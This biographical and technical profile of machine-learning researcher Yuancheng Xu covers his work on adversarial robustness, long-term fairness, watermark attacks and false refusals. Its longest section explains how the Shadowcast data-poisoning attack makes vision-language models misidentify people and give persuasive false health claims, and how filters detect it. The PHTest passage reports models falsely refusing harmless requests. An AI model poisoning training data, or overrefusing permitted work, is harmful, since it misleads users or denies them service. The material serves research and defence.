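# Yuancheng Xu: career and research on robustness, fairness, data poisoning and alignment

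## Education, collaborators and career

Yuancheng Xu (徐源诚) is a machine learning researcher who has studied how AI systems fail or do harm. Xu's papers cover tampered inputs that fool image classifiers, automated decisions that disadvantage one group over time, corrupted training data, and steering language models toward what people want. Xu did this research as a doctoral student in applied mathematics at the University of Maryland, College Park, under Furong Huang, and has since turned to video generation at Eyeline Labs, a research group linked to Netflix.

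### Problems and basic terms

In the doctoral dissertation *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025), Xu sorts these problems by whether they arise while a model is learning, while people are using it, or over a long run of decisions. A machine learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the model's outputs on many examples with the desired outputs and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset, and it usually takes far less computation than training from scratch. The period after training is called inference time or test time.

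An adversarial example is an input changed slightly at test time, often invisibly to people, so that a model gets it wrong. DyART, a training method that Xu and four co-authors published in 2023, makes classifiers harder to fool in this way. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with part of a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves, and the attacker need not touch the model again. Shadowcast, Xu's study of poisoning, concerns vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in free text. Poisoning these models can do more harm than poisoning a classifier, which can only output a wrong label, because they can support an error with a fluent explanation. Xu calls this "coherent misinformation" in the dissertation's abstract.

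A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This procedure doesn't guarantee a helpful or harmless result, so developers have people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and train a reward model on many such comparisons to score responses. They then usually fine-tune the language model to produce responses that score highly. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps the language model's weights fixed and uses a reward model to influence the choice of each token during generation.

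The fairness work, a method called ELBERT, applies to decisions that a system makes repeatedly about the same population, such as loan approvals, which affect who can borrow later.

### From mathematics to Netflix

Xu studied mathematics at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, China, from 2016 to 2020, and spent a visiting term at New York University's Courant Institute. On a homepage written in spring 2024, Xu mentions two early projects that had little to do with AI safety. One, with Christina Ramirez at the University of California, Los Angeles, was on algorithms for longitudinal data (repeated measurements of the same subjects) with many correlated variables. The other, with Sukbin Lim at NYU Shanghai, was on computational neuroscience.

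Xu began the Maryland doctorate in 2020. Huang is a computer scientist, but her University of Maryland page also lists an affiliation with the applied mathematics program, which is how a mathematics student could work in her group. The page describes her research as combining trustworthy machine learning, sequential decision-making and generative AI. Xu's doctoral papers cover the same areas and are also mathematical in approach. DyART starts from an exact expression for how a classifier's decision boundary moves during training, and GenARM includes a proof that its restricted form of reward model can still steer a language model anywhere an unrestricted one could.

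Xu interned at the American cable company Comcast, at JPMorgan and at Netflix's Eyeline Studios. The JPMorgan internship is the best documented. In spring 2024 Xu's homepage announced a summer internship with the bank's AI research group, and GenARM, which appeared that October, attributes the work to the internship in a footnote. Three of Xu's co-authors on the paper, Udari Madhushani Sehwag, Alec Koppel and Sumitra Ganesh, worked at JPMorgan. Huang received faculty research awards from the bank in 2019, 2020 and 2022, and the paper acknowledges that program's support.

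Xu next worked at Eyeline Studios. USC ICT (2025), a research institute at the University of Southern California, describes Eyeline as part of the visual-effects company Scanline VFX, "Powered by Netflix," and as its research hub for virtual production and effects. Virtual production combines live filming with computer-generated scenery and characters. *Go-with-the-Flow* (Burgert, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a January paper on controlling motion in generated video, lists Xu under both Netflix Eyeline Studios and Maryland, so Xu began working at Eyeline before finishing the doctorate.

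Xu's curriculum vitae from spring 2024 gives 2025 as the expected year of the PhD. Maryland's repository received the dissertation, *Aligning AI with Human Values: A Path Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning Systems*, on August 8, 2025. The repository record lists Huang as adviser and applied mathematics and scientific computation as the department. The deposit is good evidence that Xu finished the degree, but the record gives no conferral date, and the exact date remains unconfirmed.

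Xu's present role has to be inferred from author lists. *Virtually Being* (Xu, Xian and colleagues, October 2025), a paper on putting a particular performer into generated video, lists Xu only at Eyeline Labs and no longer at Maryland. *Vista4D* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, April 2026), on re-rendering an existing video from a new camera path, lists Xu at Eyeline Labs and Netflix. It marks four authors as interns, but not Xu. Xu is therefore probably a staff researcher, but neither paper states a job title, and Xu's employment after spring 2026 is unconfirmed.

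Other researchers also publish as Yuancheng Xu, but the alignment research and the video tools are by the same person. Xu's profile on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, links to the Maryland homepage and lists both GenARM and Go-with-the-Flow.

### Collaborators

Xu wrote the DyART paper on robustness with Huang, Yanchao Sun and two specialists in the subject, Maryland professor Tom Goldstein and Micah Goldblum. Goldstein also co-authored Shadowcast, as did Manli Shu, whose Maryland dissertation, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning Systems* (2023), he supervised. Goldblum, who was at Columbia University by 2026, also co-authored Vista4D, on a subject far from robustness.

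Ning Yu is the other collaborator from both halves of Xu's career. Yu co-wrote Shadowcast and all three of the Eyeline papers above, and led the Go-with-the-Flow project. According to a biography from LA SIGGRAPH, the Los Angeles chapter of the computer graphics society, Yu has a joint doctorate from Maryland and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics and is a lead research scientist at Netflix. The author lists are consistent with Yu having helped Xu move into the film industry, but they don't establish it.

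Xu's fellow student Bang An was a doctoral student of Huang's and had earlier been on the research staff of IBM Research China, according to the University of Maryland's notice for An's talk *Towards AI Alignment*. An co-authored GenARM and led two other papers that Xu co-authored, one about image watermarks and the other about chatbots that refuse too much.

#### A benchmark for image watermarks

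An invisible watermark is a signal embedded in an image that software can detect but people cannot see. Companies with image generators can use one to show that an image came from AI or to trace it to the user who made it. A watermark is of little use if altering the image removes it, and in early 2024 researchers still had no common way to measure how well watermarks survive. Earlier evaluations had each used between 2 and 12 attacks and measured success differently.

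An, Ding, Rabbani and colleagues (2024) built *WAVES*, a standard test for watermarks with 26 attacks, ranging from everyday changes such as cropping and compression to deliberate attempts at removal. They ran it on Stable Signature, Tree-Ring and StegaStamp, three watermarking methods that embed the signal in quite different ways, using 5,000 images from each of three datasets. The test is stricter than its predecessors in two ways. Because telling a photographer that a real picture is AI-made does harm, the benchmark counts how many watermarked images a detector still catches when it may wrongly flag only one unmarked image in a thousand, whereas some earlier studies allowed one in a hundred. It also scores the damage to the picture alongside the loss of the watermark, using eight measures of image quality, since an attack that ruins the image gains the attacker little.

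The three methods had different weaknesses. One family of attacks defeated Stable Signature completely but affected StegaStamp only mildly. Both methods withstood a second family, which in the worst case reduced detection of Tree-Ring almost to zero. *WAVES* also found Tree-Ring vulnerable to the first family, contradicting an earlier study. The worst case for Tree-Ring assumed that the attacker had access to a component of the image generator. This is plausible because some commercial generators use publicly available components, a practice the paper recommends they stop.

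A later survey, *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), calls WAVES the first comprehensive benchmark of its kind. The WAVES results apply only to three methods as they stood in early 2024, so a newer watermark would have to be tested against the attacks separately.

#### Harmless requests that models refuse

A false refusal happens when a language model declines a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one. A question such as "How do I kill a mosquito?" can trigger one. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with violence or crime, and a model may respond to the wording of such requests rather than their meaning. False refusals annoy users and may also make them think less of safety training.

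Finding these failures by hand is slow. *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that generates pseudo-harmful prompts automatically and can tailor them to a particular model. The team used it to build PHTest, a test set about ten times the size of earlier collections. They labeled controversial prompts separately because people disagree about whether a model should answer some of them, so a refusal isn't clearly a mistake.

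They then tested 20 language models. Their main finding was that models that refused fewer harmless requests tended to be easier to jailbreak, or trick into producing content their developers had trained them to withhold. Many jailbreak defenses also considerably raised the rate of false refusals. A developer who reports only how often a model resists attack may therefore be reporting only part of the result, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

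The trade-off appeared among models from 2024, and the experiment does not rule out a model improving on both counts at once. Researchers are still trying to achieve this. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), which cites the paper, looks for a remedy in the example responses that developers use for safety training.

### Stated views on AI safety

Xu's stated views on AI safety come from the papers, the dissertation and Xu's homepage, which lists no talks or interviews. In 2024 the homepage listed a particular interest in "automatic search for undesirable behaviors" in language models, including those that also handle images. The false-refusal paper is an example of such a search.

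In the dissertation's abstract, Xu names malicious exploitation, misinformation and unfair decision-making as risks that grow as AI becomes a deeper part of daily life, and argues that AI systems must be trustworthy and aligned with human values to be deployed responsibly. The abstract does not mention the possibility that humans might lose control of highly capable AI, which motivates much other alignment research.

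Xu's work uses "alignment" in a practical sense. In GenARM, it means bringing a model's answers into line with human preferences, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the standard examples. Xu and colleagues add that these preferences can conflict and that the right balance differs between users. On that view, a single compromise fixed during training will serve some users badly, so it makes sense to keep the balance adjustable afterward.

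## Training robust classifiers and fair decision systems

Xu's work on robust classifiers and fair lending uses the same method. Each problem involves a quantity that is simple to define but awkward to train on. For classifiers, it is the distance from an image to the nearest point where the classifier changes its answer, and for lending, it is the share of a group's demand that the decision system meets over a long period. Xu and co-authors derived the gradient of each quantity, meaning how it responds to small changes in the model's weights, so that ordinary training algorithms could use it. They also replaced a hard maximum in each problem with a smooth approximation.

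### How a classifier's boundary moves

The standard defense against adversarial examples is adversarial training. For each training image, an algorithm searches for the small change that most increases the classifier's error, and the classifier then learns from the altered image. The search uses the same size limit for every image, although some images need a much smaller change than others before the classifier's answer changes. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked whether this procedure protects the images most at risk in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*.

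A classifier computes a score for every class and picks the highest-scoring class. Let φ(x) be the correct class's score on image x minus the highest score among the other classes. The classifier is right when φ(x) is positive, and its decision boundary is the set of inputs where φ is zero. The margin R(x) is the distance from x to the nearest point on that boundary. The experiments measure distance by the largest change to any one pixel value, so an image with a margin of 8/255 is safe from any attack that changes each value by less than 8 on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

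Every training step changes the weights and so moves the boundary. Xu and colleagues treat training as continuous in time and define the boundary's speed relative to an image as the rate of change of that image's margin, s = dR/dt. A positive speed means that the image is becoming harder to attack. If x̂ is the boundary point nearest to the image, then

speed = (rate at which training raises φ at x̂) ÷ (steepness of φ at x̂).

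When training raises φ at x̂, the classifier labels that point correctly and the boundary moves away from the image. The flatter φ is near x̂, the farther a given rise moves the boundary.

The team applied this formula to single steps of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used two partly trained networks, one with no robustness and one that already withstood attack on 42% of images. The step was meant to protect vulnerable images, but it moved the boundary closer to 28.8% of the images with margins below 8/255 in one network and 29.4% in the other, making them easier to attack. Each figure comes from one step on one batch, so the experiment shows that the conflict occurs but not how much damage it does over a full training run.

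### Training on the margin itself

DyART (Dynamics-Aware Robust Training) assigns each image a loss h(R) that depends on its margin R, and trains the classifier to lower the average loss. The function h is decreasing and convex, so the loss falls fastest at small margins and flattens out at larger ones.

Suppose a training step widens one image's margin and narrows another's by the same amount. With a convex loss, the change at the smaller margin has a larger effect, so the step lowers the total loss only if it widens the margin of the more vulnerable image. The total loss changes at the rate Σ h′(Rᵢ)sᵢ, where sᵢ is the rate at which the margin Rᵢ changes, and training has to make this sum negative. Because h′ is most negative at small margins, a boundary moving toward a vulnerable image adds a large positive term, which wider margins elsewhere must outweigh.

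DyART uses h(R) = (1/α)e^(−αR) up to a threshold r₀ and zero beyond it, so that training ignores images that are already safe. A larger α gives more priority to small margins. For the main CIFAR-10 result, Xu and colleagues set α to 3 and r₀ to 16/255. With these values, an image on the verge of misclassification carries only about 1.2 times the weight of one at the threshold.

A side experiment on a variant of the network suggests that convexity was not the main source of DyART's robustness. With α at zero, which weights all margins below the threshold equally, the classifier kept 49.65% robust accuracy at 8/255. Acting directly on margins was therefore enough to beat the best rival method, which reached 49.29%. Raising α to 8 increased robust accuracy only to 50.03%. Convexity mostly shifted protection toward smaller attacks, as it raised accuracy on unaltered images from 83.85% to 85.64%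 but lowered robust accuracy at 16/255 from 17.76% to 16.55%.

Training on margins requires their gradient, which is hard to compute because each margin comes from a search for the nearest boundary point, and the result changes with the weights. An earlier method, MMA, had an expression for this gradient, but it did not cover the pixel-by-pixel distance used here. Xu and colleagues proved that the gradient can be computed without differentiating through the search. Once an algorithm has found the nearest boundary point x̂, the gradient depends only on how φ at that point responds to the weights and to the pixels, as in the formula for speed.

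Finding x̂ still takes a lot of computation. The nearest boundary could separate the correct class from any of the others, so an exact search has to check every rival class at each iteration. DyART therefore replaces the highest rival score with a smooth maximum, (1/β) log Σ exp(βz), where z runs over the rival scores. This combines the scores into one number, so each iteration takes the same amount of computation however many classes there are. The smooth maximum is never below the true one, so the distance from the image to the smoothed boundary, the "soft margin", never exceeds the distance to the real boundary. Raising β narrows the gap between the two.

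An image has a margin only if the classifier labels it correctly, so DyART starts with ten passes of ordinary training over the data, then adds a margin loss to the usual classification loss.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The team compared DyART with seven other methods, using the same network design and testing each with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table shows the percentage of test images that DyART and two of the others classified correctly at each limit on how much a pixel value could change. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that explicitly balances ordinary accuracy against robustness.

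| Method | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65 | 79.08 | 71.24 | 53.20 | 32.94 | 16.12 |
| TRADES | 82.92 | 77.69 | 70.68 | 54.28 | 36.65 | 21.59 |
| DyART | 85.55 | 79.21 | 71.73 | 54.69 | 35.74 | 20.79 |

At an attack size of 8/255, which researchers usually use to compare defenses, DyART was only 0.41 percentage points more accurate than TRADES, and TRADES was more accurate at the two largest sizes. DyART had a clearer advantage on unaltered images, where it was 2.6 points more accurate. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, DyART was more accurate than three alternatives at every attack size, though at 8/255 it reached only 18.02%, against 17.79% for the next best method.

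When Xu and colleagues added images from a generative model to the training data, DyART's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 63.89%, and its accuracy on unaltered images to 93.69%. That gain of more than nine points is much larger than the differences between the leading training methods in the table.

### The best robust accuracy today

Similar methods have since raised the record. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached about 74% at 8/255, three points above the previous best, with a larger network and 300 million synthetic images. They chose the network size and the amount of data using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many smaller training runs.

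*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) then raised the record from 73.71% to 75.28% without retraining. It computes the average of each internal feature over the training set and replaces values close to that average with the average itself. Small fluctuations around the average carry little information about the image, but an attacker can exploit them. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed almost the same.

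That model still had the highest robust accuracy of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, took from the RobustBench leaderboard. The average was 53.44%, so DyART's result without extra data is close to average and its result with generated images is well above it. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that using a diffusion model's internal representations during training, in addition to its generated images, improves both ordinary and robust accuracy.

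Scale alone is unlikely to make classifiers fully robust. Bartoldson and colleagues found scaling laws that level off near 90% accuracy on attacked images, and estimated that reaching that level would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors, even with unlimited data. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images because some attacks had changed a picture so much that its original label no longer fitted, so 100% is the wrong target for this test.

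In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation for why small margins persist. They studied the set of all inputs that a classifier confidently assigns to one class, such as "cat." In an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas real photographs of a class vary along roughly 20. A set that large passes close to almost every image, including pictures of dogs and airplanes. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets, but even the best had far more than 20 dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues also note that published robust accuracies are upper bounds, since a stronger attack might succeed where AutoAttack fails.

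Robust training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The record holder classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, 5.9 points below the best conventional model. The network design that Xu and colleagues used reaches 96.0% with conventional training, according to Bunzel, so DyART without generated data scored more than ten points lower.

### Fairness over many decisions

Loan decisions affect later ones because borrowers who repay improve their credit scores. A fairness rule based on a single round of decisions doesn't account for this effect. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier research in which two common fairness rules could raise, lower or not change a group's credit scores after one round of lending.

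Researchers had tried to extend static fairness rules to sequential decisions by adding up the gaps between groups at each step. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, show how this can fail with a small example in which a bank receives loan applications from a blue group and a red group at two points in time.

| Group | Approved at step 1 | Approved at step 2 | Approved overall |
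|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0 of 1 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 101 |
| Red | 0 of 100 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 101 |

Both groups have an approval rate of zero at step 1 and 100% at step 2. The gap between the groups is zero at each step, so the gaps sum to zero and the bank appears perfectly fair. But across both steps, it approves almost every blue applicant and rejects almost every red one.

The step-by-step measure is flawed because it gives unequal weight to people in the same group. Each red applicant at step 1 accounts for a hundredth of that step's rate, while the lone red applicant at step 2 accounts for all of it. Suppose the bank had instead approved one red applicant at step 1 and rejected the one at step 2. The red group would still have received one loan for 101 applications, but the measured bias would jump from zero to about one. A bank trying to lower its measured bias would have a reason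 to make red applicants wait for a period with fewer applicants.

ELBERT, short for Equal Long-term Benefit Rate, calculates each group's long-term benefit rate by dividing its total supply over the whole period by its total demand. Supply is a quantity such as the group's number of approved loans at each step, and demand is a quantity such as its number of applicants. The bias of a decision policy is the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's rate, which in the example is 100/101 − 1/101, or about 0.98. Moving the red group's one approval to a different step does not change this bias. In the formal version, the totals are expected values, and a discount factor can give later steps less weight.

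Other definitions of supply and demand produce other fairness rules. If demand is the number of applicants who would repay, and supply is the number of those applicants the bank approves, ELBERT becomes a long-term version of equal opportunity, which requires that qualified people in every group have the same chance of approval. Earlier studies had used ratios of totals to evaluate particular systems. ELBERT added a general definition and a way to train a system to reduce the bias.

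### Training on a ratio

Reinforcement learning trains a decision policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Many of its algorithms use the policy gradient, which estimates how a change in the policy would affect an expected total. These algorithms depend on the total adding up step by step. The long-term benefit rate is a ratio of two totals and doesn't add up this way, so Xu and colleagues could not apply a standard algorithm to it directly.

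The quotient rule from calculus removes the obstacle. If S is a group's total supply and D its total demand, then

∇(S/D) = ∇S/D − S∇D/D².

S and D are ordinary totals, so ∇S and ∇D are standard policy gradients. The algorithm can therefore estimate everything on the right-hand side from simulated runs. In the loan example, one more approval would raise the red group's rate by 1/101. One more applicant would lower the red group's rate by about 1/101² and the blue group's by about 100/101². The demand term therefore matters most for a group that already gets most of what it asks for.

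The training objective is the reward minus α times the squared bias, where α now sets how heavily bias counts. For each decision, the method combines the effects on reward, supply and demand into one number, which replaces the usual estimate of how good the decision was. The rest of the training algorithm, the widely used PPO, stays the same.

With more than two groups, only those with the highest and lowest rates affect the bias, and the others have no effect until they become extremes themselves. ELBERT replaces the maximum and minimum with smooth versions, as DyART does with class scores, so that every group contributes. The smoothed bias is never less than the true bias and exceeds it by at most 2 log(M)/β for M groups. Both approximations are conservative, since DyART raises a lower bound on the true margin and ELBERT lowers an upper bound on the true bias.

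### Three simulated environments

Xu and colleagues tested the method in three simulations. In the first, a bank judges applicants one at a time, and one of two groups starts with lower credit scores. In the second, a health agency vaccinates at most one person per step in a social network, and fairness is measured by comparing vaccinations per new infection between two groups. In the third, an agency divides 30 units of attention among five sites to discover incidents, and fairness is based on the share of incidents found at each site.

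In lending, ELBERT reduced bias to 0.02 while still earning a high reward. That bias was 87.5% lower than that of a policy trained on reward alone and more than 75% lower than that of two other fairness methods. In the vaccination problem, ELBERT had a bias of 0.01 and earned as much reward as the reward-only policy. One competing method matched that bias but earned far less reward. In the attention problem, ELBERT had the lowest bias and the highest reward.

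The lending result is the most persuasive of these, because the team had made the other two simulations harder than their published versions, and ELBERT's advantage in those two appears only when the problem is difficult enough. All three fairness methods reached almost the same low bias in the original vaccination problem, and even the reward-only policy had a bias of only about 0.05 in the original attention problem.

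The main caveat, which the authors also raise, is that a ratio does not reflect the level of demand. A group's benefit rate can rise because the group receives more or because its demand shrinks. A fall in demand is good if it means fewer infections, but bad if it means fewer creditworthy applicants. Both changes occurred in the lending simulation, where the disadvantaged group received more loans and its number of qualified applicants fell slightly. In the attention problem, much of the reduction in bias came from more incidents at the best-served site and fewer at the worst-served one. Increasing incidents is an undesirable way to reduce bias, even though the policy missed fewer incidents overall than its rivals.

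As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose adding to the objective a term that rewards keeping a group's demand up. Demand is an ordinary total, so its gradient requires no new mathematics. They judged the changes in demand too mild to need the term and did not use it in their experiments, so its practical effect is untested. Someone would also have to decide how much demand is desirable, because the ratio does not determine that.

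Gohar and colleagues credit ELBERT with addressing earlier measures' failure to account for changes in supply and demand over time. They also note that reinforcement learning, which ELBERT uses, needs a great deal of data and often doesn't suit real-world use. ELBERT's lending policy, for example, trained for two million simulated steps, and a bank could hardly experiment on real applicants at that scale. The survey also calls for more study of the tension between fairness at each step and fairness in total. ELBERT prioritizes fairness in total, so a bank could refuse a group's applicants for years and restore the balance later by approving others from the same group, even though the people it first turned away might get nothing.

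## Poisoned training data in vision-language models

DyART protects a finished classifier from images that an attacker has slightly altered, but the same kind of alteration can also harm a model when made to its training images. In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) hid such changes in the training data of vision-language models, which then misidentified a president and described junk food as healthy.

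Xu posted the first version of the paper online on February 5, 2024. Xu and colleagues presented the work at two ICLR 2024 workshops and published the paper in the main conference track of NeurIPS 2024. ICLR and NeurIPS are both major machine learning conferences.

### False answers to ordinary questions

Most earlier research on attacking vision-language models dealt with finished models. A jailbreak, for example, needs a malicious prompt, and the harmful answer usually goes to the person who wrote it, so people who use the model for everyday purposes never see it. With poisoning, people who ask innocent questions get false answers.

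Many poisoning attacks plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Shadowcast doesn't use a trigger, so any ordinary photograph of the chosen subject can lead the model to give the false answer.

Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who can add some image-and-caption pairs to the fine-tuning data but has no control over the training or the finished model. This is plausible because developers often collect training data from the web or from crowds of contributors. Developers tend to choose fine-tuning data more carefully than the raw data used earlier in training, so a person may well look at the pairs. Shadowcast uses matching pairs, unlike earlier attacks on models that combine images and text, which used mismatched pairs that a reviewer could spot.

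### How a matching pair misleads a model

A vision-language model contains an image encoder, which converts a picture into a list of numbers called features. The language part of the model works from these features, not the picture itself. Someone can alter a picture so that its features are similar to those of another picture, even though the two look quite different to a person.

In one test, the attacker alters a photograph of Joe Biden and pairs it with an accurate caption about him. The change is too slight for people to notice, but it makes the photograph's features resemble those of a photograph of Donald Trump. During fine-tuning, the model learns to connect Trump-like features with Biden's name. If a user later uploads an unaltered photograph of Trump and asks who it shows, the model may answer "Joe Biden." A reviewer would not find the attack by checking the captions for errors,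 because the captions are accurate.

### A wrong name and a misleading story

Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of attack. A Label Attack makes the model give one short answer in place of another, such as identifying Trump as Biden. A Persuasion Attack makes it produce a false description with supporting reasons. When asked whether a hamburger and fries were healthy, one poisoned model answered yes and described the meal as fresh vegetables rich in vitamins and fiber.

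Each of the two aims had two tasks. The other labeling task made the model read a car's check-engine light as a low-fuel light, and the other persuasion task made it describe playing video games as good for children's physical health.

The experiments used open models with 7 billion parameters, mainly LLaVA-1.5. The team fine-tuned it on 3,500 clean pairs of images and detailed descriptions, plus 5 to 200 poisoned pairs. They then tested each model on 200 new photographs of the subject under attack.

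With 30 poisoned pairs, less than 1% of the data, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time in both labeling tasks. With more than 50, or about 1.4%, the model identified Trump as Biden over 95% of the time and misread the engine light over 80% of the time. Its scores on two standard image question-answering tests barely changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would have no reason to suspect an attack. The attack also worked when the team worded the questions differently.

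### How persuasive were the persuasion attacks?

A false description can be worded in many ways, so Xu and colleagues used another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to check whether each answer contained the intended claim. They compared its results with human judgments of 270 answers per task and found 99% agreement.

In a small human evaluation, eleven participants completed 18 surveys of 30 answers each, rating how coherent each answer was and how well it fitted the picture. Answers from poisoned models remained coherent and mostly relevant, with a slight drop in relevance in the junk-food task. Participants were told to disregard whether the health claims were true, so the ratings show that the false answers read well. The evaluation did not measure whether readers believed them, and users might notice a false description of their own food, such as a hamburger described as a salad.

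The surveys also covered only the models' answers. The paper bases its claim that people can't spot the poisoned images on the small size of the changes and on printed examples, which do look normal.

The video-game task is weaker evidence than the other three because LLaVA-1.5 trained only on clean data already described video games as good for physical health for about half of the test images. Xu and colleagues reasonably take this to mean that poisoning can sway a model that starts out neutral. But a 90% success rate on this task would be only about 40 points higher than with no attack.

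### When the attacker lacks the target model

In the main experiments, the attacker had a copy of the target's image encoder. This is realistic for the many products built on public components, but less so for a company that keeps its model private, so Xu and colleagues also prepared poisoned images with one model and used them against another. The attack was less effective overall, but adding more poisoned images still raised the success rate, except in the junk-food task when the images were prepared with MiniGPT-v2.

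*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, states that the poisoned behavior transfers across architectures but does not mention the drop.

The attack remained effective when training included random resizing and cropping. It also still worked after image compression in three of the four tasks.

### The case for publishing

A paper that describes a new attack could help attackers as well as defenders. Xu and colleagues say they wanted to alert developers and users, and they call for closer scrutiny of training data and stronger defenses. They tested no defenses and list this as a limitation. Data filtering and adversarial training had both helped image classifiers, but the team expected them to be costly for vision-language models and thought they might make the models worse.

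The abstract of Xu's workshop version stresses the importance of "data quality," which the conference version changes to "data integrity." The second term fits the attack better because a poisoned pair can have a clear picture and an accurate caption, and so pass any ordinary quality check, even though someone has tampered with it.

Xu's poster for *Shadowcast* describes such attacks as "causing widespread harm," which goes beyond the paper's evidence. The researchers tested models they had poisoned themselves, so the experiments show only that such harm is possible.

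### Replication on the same data and on newer models

Another team has since reproduced the main result. While studying defenses in *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran Shadowcast on the same fine-tuning dataset, and it succeeded 97.2% of the time against an undefended model. The 2024 figures are therefore unlikely to be due only to one laboratory's setup, though the dataset was just as small.

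The technique did much worse in preference training, which adjusts a model to favor the better of two answers to the same question. Jian and Yang (2026) tested this in *DPOison-VL*, using the Trump and Biden photographs from Shadowcast and adding two tasks about colors. The table shows how often each attack produced the false answer in Qwen3-VL-2B, a newer model with 2 billion parameters.

| False answer | Poisoned share of data | Shadowcast's approach | DPOison-VL |
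|---|---|---|---|
| Trump is Biden | 2% | 12.5% | 79.8% |
| A red car is blue | 5% | 1.8% | 66.5% |
| A red traffic light is green | 2% | 2.2% | 98.0% |

Making an image's features resemble those of another subject was evidently not enough here. DPOison-VL instead chooses image changes by how they would affect the model's preference between the true and false answers. The comparison limits how far the 2024 success rates apply, but it changes both the model and the type of training, so it can't show which change made Shadowcast's approach fail.

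The newer attack strengthens the broader warning in Shadowcast, because invisible changes to a small share of the images still corrupted a current model even though every written answer and preference label was correct. It requires more access than Shadowcast, since the attacker needs the full weights of the model before preference training, not just its image encoder. It is also much less effective against other models. When Jian and Yang reused images prepared for Qwen3-VL-2B on three other models, the attack succeeded on the Trump task only 12.5% to 20.5% of the time.

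### Finding the poison

According to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), defenders can remove suspicious samples before training, limit the influence of bad samples during training, or look for and repair damage afterward. TraceGuard uses the first approach. Li and colleagues compared it with three other filters on Shadowcast's data.

| Filter | Poisoned pairs removed | Clean pairs removed |
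|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore, which checks that image and caption match | 0% | 5.2% |
| VDC, which uses AI models to look for inconsistencies between image and text | 14% | 23.4% |
| Detect-CLIP, which looks for samples with unusual neighbors | 50% | 5.0% |
| TraceGuard | 100% | 7.4% |

The matching filter's complete failure is unsurprising given Shadowcast's design. TraceGuard succeeds by examining the whole dataset instead of judging each pair by itself. To change a model's behavior, a small group of poisoned samples has to push it repeatedly in the same direction, and Li and colleagues reasoned that this would leave a pattern. For each sample, one of their measures compares the samples with the most similar images to those with the most similar captions. A poisoned pair's image may resemble pictures of one subject while its caption resembles texts about another. This measure alone could catch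 90% of the Shadowcast samples while flagging 5% of the clean ones.

After TraceGuard's filtering, the attack's success rate fell from 97.2% to 0.17%, but the model's score on its normal task also fell, from about 90% to 72%. The score dropped to about 70% even when the researchers removed only the detected poisoned pairs and kept every clean one, so wrongly discarded clean data was not the main cause. The poisoned pairs have accurate captions, so the model may have learned something useful from them along with the false association. Robust Instruction Tuning, a defense that changes the training procedure, lowered the normal-task score less, by about 14 points, but it cut the attack's success rate by 89.5 points, compared with 97 for TraceGuard.

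At least for the original Shadowcast, these results answer the question that Xu and colleagues left open. A defender can find the poison without knowing its target or how much there is. An attacker who knows how the filter works is harder to stop. When Li and colleagues adapted another attack to evade TraceGuard, the filter caught fewer than 13% of the poisoned samples. With a different attack, it missed the poison at every poisoning rate they tried below 5%. The filter also removes clean data, discarding 5% to 10% of the samples in unpoisoned collections from a single source and 20% of those in a mixed one.

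DPOison-VL is harder to defend against, at least with the methods Jian and Yang tried, which did not include TraceGuard. The best of three filters found about as many poisoned images as random removal would have. Compression greatly weakened the attack on car colors but left the Trump task vulnerable. For text models, *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports poisoning that can survive defenses applied to the data.

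### Does the number or the share matter?

Xu and colleagues kept the clean data at 3,500 pairs throughout, so the number of poisoned pairs and their share of the data always rose together. The experiments therefore don't show which of the two determines the attack's success. For a model fine-tuned on a million clean pairs, 50 poisoned pairs could be enough if the number matters, but the attacker would need about 14,000 if the share does.

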